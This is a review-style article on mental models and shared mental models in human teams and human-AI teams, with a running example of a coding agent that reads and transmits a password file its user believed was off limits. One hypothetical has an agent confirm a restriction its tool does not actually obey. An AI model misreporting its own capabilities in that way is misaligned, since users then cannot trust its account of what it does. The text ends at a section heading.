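# Shared mental models between people and AI systems: definition, elicitation and alignment of reasoning

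## What a mental model is

A mental model is a person's lasting internal picture of how something works, which they use to explain what it has just done and predict what it will do next. A driver, for example, has a mental model of the car's brakes. The term comes from psychology, and researchers who study how people use computers adopted it in the 1980s. It is now a common term for what users understand, and misunderstand, about AI systems.

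*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal by Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), gives an example of a mistaken mental model. A programmer works with a coding agent, an AI program that reads, writes and runs code in her project folder. The folder also holds a file of passwords. She has listed that file in .gitignore, a text file that lists what Git, the software that records versions of her project, should leave out. She believes the agent cannot read anything listed there, but it can. During an ordinary repair, it opens the file and sends the passwords to the outside company that runs the AI model.

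Her belief is reasonable, because Git and several popular code-search tools do skip the listed files. She has applied the same rule to a tool that doesn't follow it.

### From Craik to human-computer interaction

In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in their heads. A creature with such a model can "try out various alternatives" and respond to situations before they arise, he wrote in a passage reprinted in *Modeling learner-controlled mental model learning processes by a second-order adaptive network model*. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that forecasts the tides but looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. For Craik, as *Reasoning about possibilities* explains, a model had to turn the same inputs into the same outputs as the real thing, but did not have to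 resemble it. He thought that reasoning proper used verbal rules rather than such models.

Philip Johnson-Laird, whose book *Mental Models* appeared in 1983, used the term differently. His theory began as an account of how people understand what they hear and read. It held that they build a model whose parts are related to one another in the same way as the parts of the situation it represents. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* gives the example of someone who learns that A is left of B and that B is right of C. They may picture the order A, C, B, but C, A, B fits the two statements equally well. A person who stops at the first picture will conclude that A is left of C, which the statements do not establish.

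*Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* describes a model of this kind as a temporary configuration that stands for one possible situation. Researchers on human-computer interaction often name Johnson-Laird as the founder of their concept, but they usually mean something that stays in long-term memory from one use to the next. The two senses are partly compatible. When the programmer wonders what will happen if she asks the agent to repair the login page, she builds a temporary model in Johnson-Laird's sense. She bases it on a rule from her lasting model, that the agent will leave the password file alone.

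The sense of the term that lasted came from earlier work in engineering. Specialists in manual control, who study how people steer vehicles and run machinery, had been using the phrase for at least twenty years when Rouse and Morris (1985) surveyed the field in *On Looking into the Black Box*. Cognitive scientists had only just adopted it, notably in a 1983 collection that opens with a chapter by Donald Norman. Rouse and Morris found "surprisingly few explicit definitions" in either group, which they thought was because everyone found the idea intuitively acceptable. Two years later, Carroll and Olson (1987) applied the concept to what software users know in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*.

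### Running the model

Rouse and Morris based their definition on the purposes for which people need mental models, as these recurred across the fields. They defined mental models as the mechanisms by which people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it functions and what state it is in, and predict its future states. If a mental model is simply whatever a person knows about a task, then research on the subject can only conclude that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks". They conceded that their own definition did not fully remove this problem.

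Carroll and Olson defined the term more narrowly, separating a mental model from two simpler kinds of knowledge. Users may only memorise a sequence of actions. People who printed files on the Michigan Terminal System, a university computer system, typed in long strings that were nearly meaningless to them, and many users stuck notes to the edge of the screen to remember such sequences. Other users know several methods and can choose among them. For example, to reach a passage in a long manuscript, they search for a word if it is far away and use the cursor keys if it is near. Unlike either of these kinds of knowledge, a mental model includes some idea of what happens inside the machine, so users can "run" it in their heads to see the result of an action before taking it. It also helps with unfamiliar tasks and with errors that no memorised sequence covers.

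The programmer has a model in this stricter sense because she has a definite expectation of what the agent would do near a password file, even if she has never asked it to work near one. Her expectation is false, but it doesn't need to be true for her to have a model.

Most later work combines these two definitions. In *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022) describe mental models as long-term knowledge structures that people use to describe, explain and predict the world around them. They say people simplify these models as far as they can while giving up as little performance as possible, so the models always leave out some information. Mental models also depend on context. For example, an air force pilot uses one in combat and an entirely different one to think about the economy.

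*Some Observations on Mental Models* (Norman, 1983) shows most clearly how roughly people simplify. Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators while they thought aloud, and questioned them afterwards. All were reasonably experienced, yet they distrusted either the machine or their own grasp of it. They pressed CLEAR several times before each problem, although one of the calculators needed only two presses and the others did not need clearing at all. Some said the extra presses were a superstition. One woman wrote down partial results because she feared she would wipe the memory by mistake.

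Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete, that people have little ability to run them, and that they confuse similar devices with one another. He also thought the habits made some sense. Pressing CLEAR too often takes almost no effort, works on every calculator and spares the user from remembering what each machine needs. Norman's observations were informal and he gives no counts, so they are better evidence that such habits exist than of how common they are. The programmer's mistake is similar. She applies one simple rule, "Whatever I list in .gitignore stays out of it", to many tools, which saves her from learning the particulars of each. Unlike an extra press of CLEAR, her rule can do real harm when it is wrong.

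The literature is less settled on how mental models change. Norman called them unstable because people forget the details of systems they have not used for a while, and he thought people keep adjusting a model until it gives workable results. Andrews and colleagues describe models as slow to evolve. They report a disagreement over whether models change gradually, and faster in beginners, or in spurts when a new model replaces the old one. The programmer may never start the adjustment Norman describes, because the agent reads the passwords but the repair succeeds, so the result seems workable to her.

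### Whose model, and of what

Norman distinguished four things that are easily confused when people talk about "the mental model" of a system. The target system, t, is what a person is learning or using. A conceptual model, C(t), is an account that designers, teachers or scientists devise to represent that system accurately, consistently and completely. The user's model, M(t), is what the user actually has in mind. C(M(t)) is a researcher's model of the user's model.

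| | Norman's notation | In the coding-agent case |
|---|---|---|
| Target system | t | The agent as it runs on the programmer's computer |
| Designer's model | C(t) | Its makers' account of which files it can open and where their contents go |
| User's model | M(t) | The programmer's belief that the agent cannot read what .gitignore lists |
| Researcher's model of the user's model | C(M(t)) | An interviewer's note that she takes .gitignore for a privacy setting |

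One of the last two rows can change while the other stays the same. Suppose that instead of thinking of .gitignore as a privacy setting, the programmer thinks that the agent works from the copy of the project that Git has recorded, which does not include the password file. Either belief would lead her to expect that the passwords are safe, so an interviewer who asked only about the passwords could not tell which one she held. But if she thinks that the agent sees only Git's copy, she will also expect it to miss a file that she created a minute ago and has not yet recorded.

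Norman set three requirements for a good C(M(t)). It should contain the user's relevant beliefs, whether they came from observation, instruction or inference. The parts of the model that she can consult should correspond to things she can observe about the system. And it should allow prediction, so it must include the limits on what a human mind can work out. The second requirement matters here. Many coding agents list files as they open them, so evidence against the programmer's belief may appear on her screen, but she can use it only if she reads it.

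Carroll and Olson also distinguished models by purpose. A researcher wants a descriptive model of what the user knows, while a designer wants a prescriptive model of what the user should know. They noted that writers often failed to say whether a model was of the task, the interface or the machinery behind it. The programmer's error is about the machinery, and she may be entirely right about the task and the interface.

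Schulz, in *From Mental Models to Algorithmic Imaginaries to Co-Constructive Mental Models*, objects that Norman's scheme is lopsided because experts build both the model of the system and the model of the user. The expert's view therefore always takes precedence, and the user's own way of making sense of the technology counts only as a departure from it. The objection has some force where a system's proper use is open to dispute, since users often find uses that no designer planned. It has much less force where the question is factual, such as whether a file of passwords went from the computer to the provider, because the answer does not depend on the designer's point of view.

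### Functional and structural models

A functional model describes how a system responds to given conditions, while a structural model describes how it works inside. The belief "If I list a file in .gitignore, the agent will not read it" is functional but false. Somebody could correct it with another functional statement: the agent may read any file in the folder unless one of its own settings forbids it.

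A structural correction would take longer. The agent is a program running on the programmer's computer, usually with the same file access as she has. When it opens a file, it sends the text in a request to the model on the provider's servers. The .gitignore file is an instruction to Git, which is not involved in these steps. From this explanation she could work out for herself what happens to the passwords, and also work out cases nobody had mentioned, such as passwords that appear in the output of a command the agent runs.

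*Mental models*, a set of lecture notes from UC Irvine, describes the usual trade-off between functional and structural models. Functional models serve well for everyday use. Structural models help when something breaks down, but they are hard to acquire from use alone. Even after months of successful repairs, for example, the programmer would have learned nothing about where the text of her files goes.

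Researchers differ on what knowledge counts as a mental model. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair taught people to operate a control panel of switches, knobs and lights. They counted only knowledge of the internal mechanism as a mental model, and called it a "device model". Carroll and Olson also define a mental model as knowledge of how the system works. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) take the terms "functional" and "structural" from earlier work on a music recommender and count both kinds as mental models. They describe a functional model mainly as knowing how to use the system, which is close to what Carroll and Olson called knowledge of methods. In their scheme, a structural model includes the functional one and adds to it.

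Some users' models fit neither heading. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026), a review of 88 studies, also describes models built on analogy and models that treat the AI as something like a person. The programmer might, for instance, think of the agent as a colleague who would not open a drawer marked private.

### Schemas, situation awareness and folk theories

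Psychologists had the concept of a schema before that of a mental model. A schema is a structure in memory for a generic concept, with slots that particular cases fill. The programmer's schema for an "ignore file" describes a list of names, kept in the project folder, that some tool will skip. It lets her recognise such a file at a glance in an unfamiliar project. Her mental model of the agent goes further, because she can run it to predict what the agent will do with this file tomorrow. Andrews and colleagues report this contrast between a static structure and one that people can run, but note that some authors treat the two terms as equivalent. Others class mental models as a special kind of schema.

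Situation awareness, a concept from Mica Endsley, is a person's grasp of the current facts. Researchers have studied it mostly in air combat and military command. It depends on perception and working memory as well as mental models, so it can fail even when the model is sound. A second programmer might have an accurate model, knowing that the agent can read every file in the folder, but have poor situation awareness because she is looking at her phone when it opens the passwords. The first programmer might see the file's name appear in the agent's log but not understand what she has seen because her model is faulty.

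Folk theories are harder to distinguish from mental models. They are usually understood as informal explanations that ordinary users hold and share about a whole class of technology, such as the belief that AI tools respect a computer's privacy settings. The programmer may well have derived from this folk theory her belief that the agent would not read her password file, which is part of her mental model of one system. Schulz discusses a related concept, media scholar Taina Bucher's "algorithmic imaginary", which includes people's ideas of what algorithms should be as well as what they are. The programmer's indignation on learning that the agent had read her passwords would belong to this imaginary. A mental model yields predictions, which can be accurate even if the person holding it thinks the tool's behaviour is outrageous.

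### Loose usage in research on AI

Research on AI often ignores these boundaries. Sanchez and colleagues complain that authors use "mental model" interchangeably with "folk theory" and "sensemaking", and that each way of studying mental models rests on its own assumption about what they are. Three studies illustrate these differences. Rismani and colleagues tried to induce mental models by showing 48 people one of two videos about a writing assistant, one on how to use it and one that also explained how it works. They also describe work by Gero and colleagues on a cooperative game played with an AI, in which the player's model had three parts: how the AI behaves overall, what it knows about various topics, and how it behaves in a single output. They also cite Mehmood and colleagues, who report mental models of language models that range from the helpful tool to the suspicious actor.

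The last of these is closer to an attitude than to a model a person could mentally run. Someone who regards AI as a suspicious actor may well keep passwords away from a coding agent, and would be right to, but they can't work out from that attitude alone whether the agent can read a file listed in .gitignore. We can therefore infer little about mental models in Carroll and Olson's sense from a finding about "mental models" in this one.

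Sanchez and colleagues expect AI agents to strain the concept further, because these systems are opaque, adapt, and act for the user across files, applications and the web. Their paper is a workshop proposal and reports no measurements, but a comparison with Norman's calculators makes the claim plausible. Those calculators stayed the same for as long as his subjects owned them, and a designer could fully explain every key. The maker of a coding agent can change the underlying model, or the rules about which files it may open, in a routine update. A programmer who correctly learned what her agent could read may therefore be wrong months later, even if she has forgotten nothing.

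## When a team's mental models count as shared

Each member of a team has their own mental model of the task and the team. Together, these models are called a shared mental model when they lead the members to compatible expectations. Psychologists who worked with military teams proposed the idea around 1990, after noticing that members of expert teams often coordinated without speaking.

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, turned this observation into a hypothesis. Members with similar models of the task and of each other can predict what their teammates will need and do, and can act before anyone asks, so the team coordinates and performs better. The benefit should be greatest when there is no time to talk.

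Suppose the programmer with the coding agent has a colleague who releases finished repairs to customers. If both think a repair is ready once it passes its tests, he can release it without hearing from her. But if she thinks he waits for her message, she may leave an unfinished repair where he will find it, and he will release it because it passes its tests. Both may understand the software well but not share an expectation of what he will do.

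Cannon-Bowers and colleagues proposed that each team member holds up to four models. Later researchers usually merge them into two, as the last column shows.

| Model | What it covers | What both programmers might believe | Later grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Procedures, possible outcomes and how to handle them | A repair is ready once it passes its tests | Taskwork |
| Equipment | The technical systems and how they work | The agent can open any file in the project folder | Taskwork |
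| Team | Teammates' knowledge, skills, attitudes and habits | He knows the database better than she does | Teamwork |
| Team interaction | Roles, responsibilities and patterns of communication | He releases repairs without waiting for a message | Teamwork |

The two-part version comes from *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu and colleagues, 2000), which separates a team's understanding of the job from its understanding of the people doing it. A team can agree about one while disagreeing about the other. For example, two programmers may have the same idea of how to repair a login page while each expects the other to test it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) places the capabilities and limitations of equipment under taskwork, the job side of this division, so a mistaken belief about which files an agent can read would be a taskwork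 error.

### Sharing as giving the same answers

To test the hypothesis, a researcher has to decide how similar two models must be, and in what respects. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen gave an exact definition in 2010, which Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2011), in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, restate. It starts from a set of questions, Q, that the model has to answer. The members of a team share a model M to the extent θ if each member A has a mental model M_A that meets two conditions:

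SO(M, M_A, Q) = 1 and Agr(M, M_A, Q) ≥ θ

SO is subject overlap, and a value of 1 means M_A covers the same questions as M. Agr is agreement, the extent to which the two models give the same answers, so sharing is a matter of degree. If θ is 0.9 and agreement is a simple proportion, every member's model gives the same answer as M to at least nine questions in ten.

The result depends on which questions are in Q. Suppose the programmer thinks .gitignore is a privacy setting, while her colleague thinks the agent sees only Git's copy of the project. They will give the same answer about the passwords but different answers about a file she has just created. They agree on every answer if Q contains only the password question, but on only half if it contains both questions.

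Some researchers compare how people organise their knowledge as well as what they know. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* defines a mental model as a set of concepts and the associations among them, and people share a model to the degree that these overlap. On this view, the two programmers' models differ even if nobody asks about the new file.

A team doesn't have to agree about everything. Jonker and colleagues give the example of a firefighter at an accident, who does not need to know the details of the injuries that the ambulance crew is treating. Keeping everyone informed about everything would also take too much time. Jonker and colleagues therefore divide a team's model into components, score how well each one is shared, and add up the scores, weighting each by how much the component matters in the circumstances.

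The paper tests the idea on teams of three software agents that had to deliver coloured blocks in a set order. The fastest agents told each other both where the blocks were and which block they meant to fetch. When every block in the order had a different colour, agents that exchanged only one kind of information did no better than agents that exchanged nothing. This is a problem for the weighted sum, because adding separate scores cannot represent a benefit that appears only when a team shares both. The paper describes the work as a pilot and acknowledges that a different formula may suit a different situation.

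### Whether a shared model has to be accurate

Jonker's definition does not require the answers to be right. If the programmer and her colleague both believe that the agent cannot read the password file, they fully share that belief even if the agent can read the file and send the passwords out.

Researchers disagree about whether accuracy belongs in the definition. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* reports that Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen left it out because someone can measure accuracy without comparing teammates. When DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) pooled the results of earlier research in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, they likewise excluded studies that compared team members with an expert but not with each other.

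The 1993 definition of shared mental models, under which they enable team members to "form accurate explanations and expectations for the task", includes accuracy. Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who studies how to measure team knowledge, warned that "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong". Some theorists have gone further, arguing that models improve performance only if they are both shared and accurate.

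Andrews and colleagues sensibly distinguish two cases. Sometimes any rule will do as long as everyone follows it, such as which side to pass on in a corridor, so the team members' models only need to be similar. Other questions have a right answer whatever the team thinks, such as how a plane handles, and there the models also need to be accurate.

It seems best to leave accuracy out of the definition of a shared mental model and measure it alongside similarity. With a single combined score, researchers couldn't tell whether a team did badly because its members disagreed or because they all made the same mistake. Team members can often resolve a disagreement by talking to each other, but correcting a shared mistake requires outside information, and talking may only make them more confident in it.

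Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, point out that a highly accurate team model is necessarily widely shared, but that members can also share an inaccurate one. For example, two people who are each right on 80% of a set of yes/no questions must agree on at least 60% of them, and if both are right on every question, they must agree on every question. But they can agree completely at any level of accuracy, including zero.

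Measuring accuracy also requires a standard, and for many teamwork questions the only one available is an expert's opinion. But experts differ. Lim and Klein used three army captains as experts, and the captains' models had an average similarity of .71 for taskwork and .59 for teamwork on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Measures of a team's knowledge

Cooke and her colleagues set out a family of measures in 2000. Andrews and colleagues still regard that work as the most valuable on the subject. Among the measures are:

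- Similarity: how many questions two teammates answer alike.
- Accuracy: how many questions each member answers correctly, averaged over the team.
- Accuracy on one's own role (Cooke's "heterogeneous accuracy"): how well each member answers the questions that concern their own job.
- Accuracy on others' roles ("inter-positional accuracy"): how well each member answers the questions that concern their teammates' jobs.
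- Knowledge distribution: how much of the important information at least one member knows.

The last three allow for specialisation. In a complex job nobody can know everything, so low similarity may only mean the members have divided the work sensibly. But knowing something about teammates' jobs seems to help. Cooke studied teams ranging from avionics troubleshooters to undergraduates, and found that over time they often became less specialised and more accurate about each other's roles. Performance improved along with this accuracy.

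Perceived mutual understanding, a different kind of measure, is how similar the members believe their views to be, whether or not they are right. Researchers usually ask about it directly, and *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022) combines questionnaire items from across the literature into one scale. Perceived understanding also correlates with performance, but it is easy to confuse with actual mutual understanding. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's larger review of the research, cites a study that measured "shared cognition" with three statements, including "We understand each other", which people can sincerely agree with even when they are mistaken.

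Cooke also argued for questioning the team as a group, so that its members have to agree on one set of answers. Their answers would reflect who defers to whom, which matters in real work but is missed by averaging individual scores. Few researchers have tested teams this way.

### Two pairs and ten questions

In a hypothetical example, two pairs of programmers answer ten yes/no questions about their work, such as whether the agent can read files listed in .gitignore. In the first pair, both members are right on three questions, both are wrong on six, and only one is right on the remaining question. In the second pair, both are right on six questions, and each member is the only one right on two of the other four. Since each question has only two possible answers, members who are both wrong have given the same answer.

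| | Pair one | Pair two |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 90% | 60% |
| Mean accuracy | 35% | 80% |
| Questions that at least one member gets right | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

If sharing means agreement, pair one shares a model much more than pair two does. Its members will rarely surprise each other, and they will probably feel they understand each other well. They will also make the same mistakes at the same time, so neither will object. Pair two knows far more, but its members will disagree about four questions in ten.

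Jonker's definition makes the gap smaller because it compares each member with M instead of with the other member. For pair two, M can be the list of correct answers. Each member matches that list on eight questions, so they share it to the extent 0.8. For pair one, the best choice of M is either member's own list, which they share to the extent 0.9. The two pairs therefore score nearly the same on sharing, although one is more than twice as accurate as the other.

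Measuring accuracy separately for each role can distinguish two cases that have the same figures in the table. Suppose the four questions on which pair two disagrees concern the members' own jobs, two for each job. If each member is right only about their own job, they score 100% on their own role and zero on the other's for these questions. Both can do their work, but each will mispredict the other, which is the failure that the 1993 hypothesis describes. If each is right only about the other's job, the scores are reversed. Neither can then do their own part unaided, though each could correct the other if they talked.

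Some agreement will also happen by chance. Two people who toss a coin for every answer will agree on half the questions on average, and they have a 38% chance of agreeing on at least six out of ten. Pair two's 60% is therefore weak evidence that its members have anything in common. Coin tossers would reach pair one's 90% about 1% of the time. A common correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by its maximum possible value. With coin tosses as the baseline, pair one scores (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8 and pair two scores 0.2.

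However, coin tosses are a poor baseline for people who know their subject. If two people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of yes/no questions. Pair two agrees less often than that because its members never make the same mistake. This lowers their similarity score, but it also means that at least one of them knows the answer to every question.

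### Evidence from human teams

Mathieu and colleagues, who included Cannon-Bowers and Salas, tested the hypothesis on 56 pairs of undergraduates. Each pair flew a series of missions in a PC combat flight simulation. The students separately compared concepts from the task and from teamwork, two at a time, and a computer program scored how closely the two students' comparisons matched. Pairs with more similar models of either the task or the team later worked together better and performed better.

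Their analysis also supported the proposed explanation. Teams with more similar models had better "team process", which includes coordination, cooperation and communication, and teams with better process performed better. Once the researchers controlled for process, similarity had no significant link with performance. Lim and Klein summarise a similar laboratory study from five years later, in which Mathieu and colleagues found that similarity was linked to process and performance for taskwork models but not for teamwork models.

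Lim and Klein studied 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army, each with seven or eight conscripts and led by a sergeant. The army had assigned the soldiers to teams at random. Ten weeks after the teams formed, each soldier compared 14 statements about tasks and equipment in pairs, rating how related the two were, and did the same for 14 statements about teamwork, for a total of 182 ratings. Three weeks later, the teams spent a day on a jungle course, where trained assessors scored them on six tasks, such as laying an ambush and evacuating the injured.

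Similarity of taskwork models correlated with performance at .29, and similarity of teamwork models at .21. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) Accuracy, measured against the captains' ratings, correlated with performance at .42 for taskwork models and .23 for teamwork models. In a joint analysis, similarity and accuracy of taskwork models each contributed separately to predicting performance. For teamwork models, the separate contribution of similarity fell just short of statistical significance.

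Lim and Klein had also expected similarity to help more in teams with accurate models, since agreeing on the wrong priorities should do a team little good, but they found no such effect. Mathieu and colleagues did find one in their later study, where the best teams shared high-quality teamwork models. Lim and Klein note that such effects are hard to detect, and 71 teams may not have been enough.

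The soldiers' models were not very similar. The average score was .20, so two soldiers' networks of concepts shared about a fifth of their links. Most teams scored within a few hundredths of that average. The study therefore compares teams that shared little with teams that shared slightly more, and it provides no evidence about teams whose members agree about nearly everything.

It is also hard to tell how far .20 exceeds chance without knowing how many links the soldiers' networks contained. The 14 statements form 91 possible pairs. Two networks of 20 links each, drawn at random from those pairs, would score about .12, and two networks of 30 links each would score about .20.

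In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 23 studies of how similar teammates' mental models are. After they corrected for unreliable measurement, similarity correlated with performance at .33 across 19 samples and 1,363 teams. They estimated that the true correlation lies between .22 and .44 in most settings, so the association seems moderate and dependable.

The association with team process was weaker, at .22 across 1,238 teams, and it varied widely, from −.06 to .50 in most settings. Some of this variation came from how researchers measured similarity. The correlation with process was .27 when people rated how related pairs of concepts were, but −.05 when they answered ordinary questionnaires. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that similarity predicts process only when a measure captures how people organise their knowledge, but they add that the comparisons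 between particular methods rest on few studies.

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* covers 65 studies, including some of the same ones, so it is not an independent check. Its wider scope lets it compare similarity with other features of a team's knowledge. The correlation with performance was .30 for similarity, .34 for accuracy and .44 for transactive memory, in which members know different things and know who knows what. By the paper's own criterion, the difference between similarity and accuracy is too small to matter.

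Pair two in the example could work this way. If each member knows which questions to leave to the other, the pair can get all ten right while agreeing on only six. The higher figure for transactive memory suggests that well-organised differences may help a team at least as much as agreement does. However, only four of the 65 studies behind this comparison measured both transactive memory and agreement in the same teams.

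### What the correlations leave open

Similar models may improve teamwork, but good teamwork can also make models more similar, because people who plan and talk together learn how their teammates think. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus say the influence runs in both directions. In the flight simulation and the army study, the researchers measured models before the performance they wanted to predict, so that performance cannot have produced the similarity. But good teamwork before the models were measured could have led to both the similarity and the later performance.

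A third factor might also produce both similar mental models and good performance. A good sergeant could teach the whole team the same approach and lead it well on the day. In Lim and Klein's study, random assignment kept like-minded soldiers from choosing each other, and the analysis allowed for differences between battalions, but the sergeants still differed from team to team. In their larger review, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus checked two other possible explanations, cohesion and team behaviour. Together these accounted for 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. However, their measure of cognition included transactive memory, so similarity alone may not explain the whole increase.

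In the army teams, the similarity of members' mental models correlated with their accuracy at .57 for taskwork and .53 for teamwork, as one would expect if accurate people tend to agree. A study that measures only similarity may therefore attribute benefits to agreement that actually come from accuracy.

Similar mental models are thought to improve performance by helping teammates predict each other, but the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that similarity and performance are associated. The soldiers in Lim and Klein's study rated how statements were related and never had to predict what a teammate would do. The pooled correlations also fit the mechanism poorly. Similarity correlates with team process at .22, and an earlier meta-analysis found that process correlates with performance at .31. If similar models led to good performance only by improving process, similarity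 and performance should correlate at about .22 × .31, or .07, but the actual figure is .33. Either researchers are measuring the wrong parts of process, or similar models go with good performance for some other reason.

If shared mental models help teams by letting them coordinate without talking, the benefit should be largest in action teams, such as combat units, which often have no time for discussion. Similar or accurate models did predict process better in action teams (.33) than in decision-making teams (.15). But their correlation with performance was lowest in action teams (.25) and higher in decision-making teams (.40) and project teams (.52).

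Similar mental models may also help by making good teamwork more effective, rather than by producing it. In *Shared mental models as moderators of team process-performance relationships*, teams planned a simulated construction project. Good team process improved performance more in teams whose mental models of teamwork were more similar.

Experiments could settle some of these questions, but many that are presented as studies of shared mental models never measure them. Andrews and colleagues describe one in which researchers gave teams shared displays and assumed that the teams therefore had shared task models. Even if training improved performance, the cause would be unclear if members' models became both more similar and more accurate. A cleaner test would teach teams arbitrary conventions, such as names for locations on a map. In some teams, all members would learn the same names, while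 in others they would learn conflicting ones. Since no name is more correct than another, any difference in performance would have to come from agreement.

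## What a person and an AI system can share

Suppose the colleague who releases the programmer's repairs leaves, and the coding agent takes over his job. She still needs to know when a repair will reach customers, and the agent's actions still have to fit her expectations. With her colleague, this depended on their mental models agreeing. The agent may have nothing a psychologist would call a mental model, so it is less obvious what she and the agent could share.

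Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen's definition of sharing avoids this difficulty because it compares only answers. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* notes that they wrote the definition to treat people and software agents as interchangeable.

### Models on both sides

In Andrews and colleagues' account, the person needs a model of the task and of the AI system as a teammate, and the system needs a model of the task and of the person. Prior knowledge, the other teammate, the system's designer and experience of the task can all shape each model. As the two work together, their models converge, and the parts that lead them to the same predictions make up the shared mental model.

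A designer can train the person but may write the AI system's entire contribution to the shared model by hand. Almost any system that can do its job has a task model, in the loose sense that parts of it represent the world it works on. It usually lacks a team model, because a program built for one task makes no inferences about the people who use it.

That last claim is less true now than when the paper appeared in 2022. A language model can infer from a conversation that the programmer is a beginner, and explain more, without a component built for that purpose. But if nothing carries over to the next conversation, it lacks the lasting mental model of her that a human colleague would form.

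Much of a system's behaviour is also fixed. If a robot always keeps right in a corridor, people have to keep right too. Andrews and colleagues conclude that similarity is not enough in such cases. The machine's behaviour determines which expectation is correct, and the person has to learn it. The same applies to the programmer's belief about .gitignore, since she cannot negotiate with the agent about which files its tools can open.

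They also found no study that had measured the mental models of both the human and the AI members of a team. Rating scales and interviews seemed unsuitable for software, so they suggested asking both direct factual questions about the task and the team. A language model can now answer interview questions, but its answers are useful only if they predict its behavior.

### Who holds a model of whom

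*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) provides a notation for telling all these models apart. The superscript shows what a model describes, and the subscript shows who holds it. H or h stands for the human, R or r for the AI system (from "robot"), and ∗ for the task as a whole, including what each side wants and can do. A model without a subscript belongs to the thing it describes.

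| Model | What it describes | Who holds it | In the coding-agent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| M^∗ | The whole task | Nobody (it is the truth) | The agent can open the password file and send its contents to the provider |
| M^∗_h | The whole task | The person | The agent will repair the login page and the passwords will stay private |
| M^∗_r | The whole task | The AI system | The login page must work, and any file in the folder may help |
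| M^H | The person | The person | She wants a working login page and private passwords |
| M^R | The AI system | The AI system | It has a tool that opens files |
| M^R_h | The AI system | The person | It cannot read what .gitignore lists |
| M^H_r | The person | The AI system | She wants a working login page |

The leak happens because the user's model of the agent, M^R_h, is wrong, and because the agent's model of the programmer, M^H_r, leaves out something the programmer cares about. Correcting either model might have prevented the leak.

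The notation can also describe a case where the two sides agree and are both wrong. Suppose the agent's instructions put ignored files off limits, but its file tool opens them anyway. The programmer also believes these files are off limits, and if she asks, the agent will confirm it. M^R_h then matches M^R, but both differ from M^∗.

Zahedi and colleagues separate what a system takes the person to believe (M^H_r) from what the system holds to be true (M^∗_r). An agent that recorded both "She thinks these passwords are private" and "They are not" could act on the difference in two ways. It could tell her that it can read the password file, which would change her model, or it could leave her model alone and behave as she expects by not opening the file. Zahedi and colleagues call the first "model communication" and the second "model following", and they sort a large body of research under these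 headings.

Some systems use an estimate of a person's model to decide what to tell that person about the task. All the work of this kind in their survey assumes the estimate is correct, so that M^H_r equals M^H. A system built on that assumption cannot detect errors in its estimate.

### A robot's model of its team

In 2017, Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams set out in detail what a machine would need in order to hold such models. Their framework is for robots that work with human rescuers, for instance after a biological attack on a stadium. It stores statements in formal logic, in five groups:

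- what each person or robot can do, perceive and tends to do
- what each currently knows, believes, wants and is doing
- the team's rules and obligations, such as who may give orders to whom
- types of activity and equipment, such as what a stretcher is for
- the roles in the team and what each requires.

Other processes keep these statements up to date. Some estimate people's workload from signs such as heart rate and speaking speed. Others predict how a new assignment would affect someone and move tasks away from people who are overloaded. The robots share their information, so if one detects that a room has collapsed, the others are updated too.

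In one example, a rescuer orders the first robot to go to a triage station and the second robot to follow the first. She then asks the second robot where it is going. Nobody has given it a destination, but it can work one out. The order gave the first robot the goal of being at the station, and a robot with that goal is going there. A further rule covers followers:

FOLLOW(A1, A2) ∧ GOINGTO(A2, L) ⇒ GOINGTO(A1, L)

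If A1 is following A2, and A2 is going to location L, then A1 is going to L too. The second robot therefore answers that it is going to the triage station. When the rescuer gives the order, the robots also record that she wants to know they heard her, so they acknowledge the order.

The designers ran a minimal version of these rules on a robot. The exchange shows useful reasoning about a teammate's goals, but that teammate is another robot. A second example depends on what a person believes. Two stations each need a medical kit, and both robots carry one. The first robot is closer to the rescuer assigned to the second station, so he could collect his kit fastest from that robot. But he is out of contact, and the robots' only information is that he thinks the second robot has a kit. He will probably walk towards the second robot, so it goes to meet him and the first takes its kit to the other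 station. The robots plan around his beliefs, M^H_r, instead of following the better plan that their own information would support.

Andrews and colleagues object that the framework treats a shared mental model as something one teammate has, although the term refers to a relation between teammates. The robots have a detailed model of the rescuer, but nothing compares it with what he actually thinks. If he has also seen the first robot's kit, the robots' plan may send everyone the wrong way. A later implementation by Gervits and colleagues did not resolve the objection, because it tested sharing between robots and never elicited the human's model.

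The framework also has robots treat whatever a teammate tells them as true. Because knowledge is pooled, one rescuer's mistake can reach every robot at once. The team would then score very well on similarity even though the shared belief is wrong.

### Whether software can share an understanding

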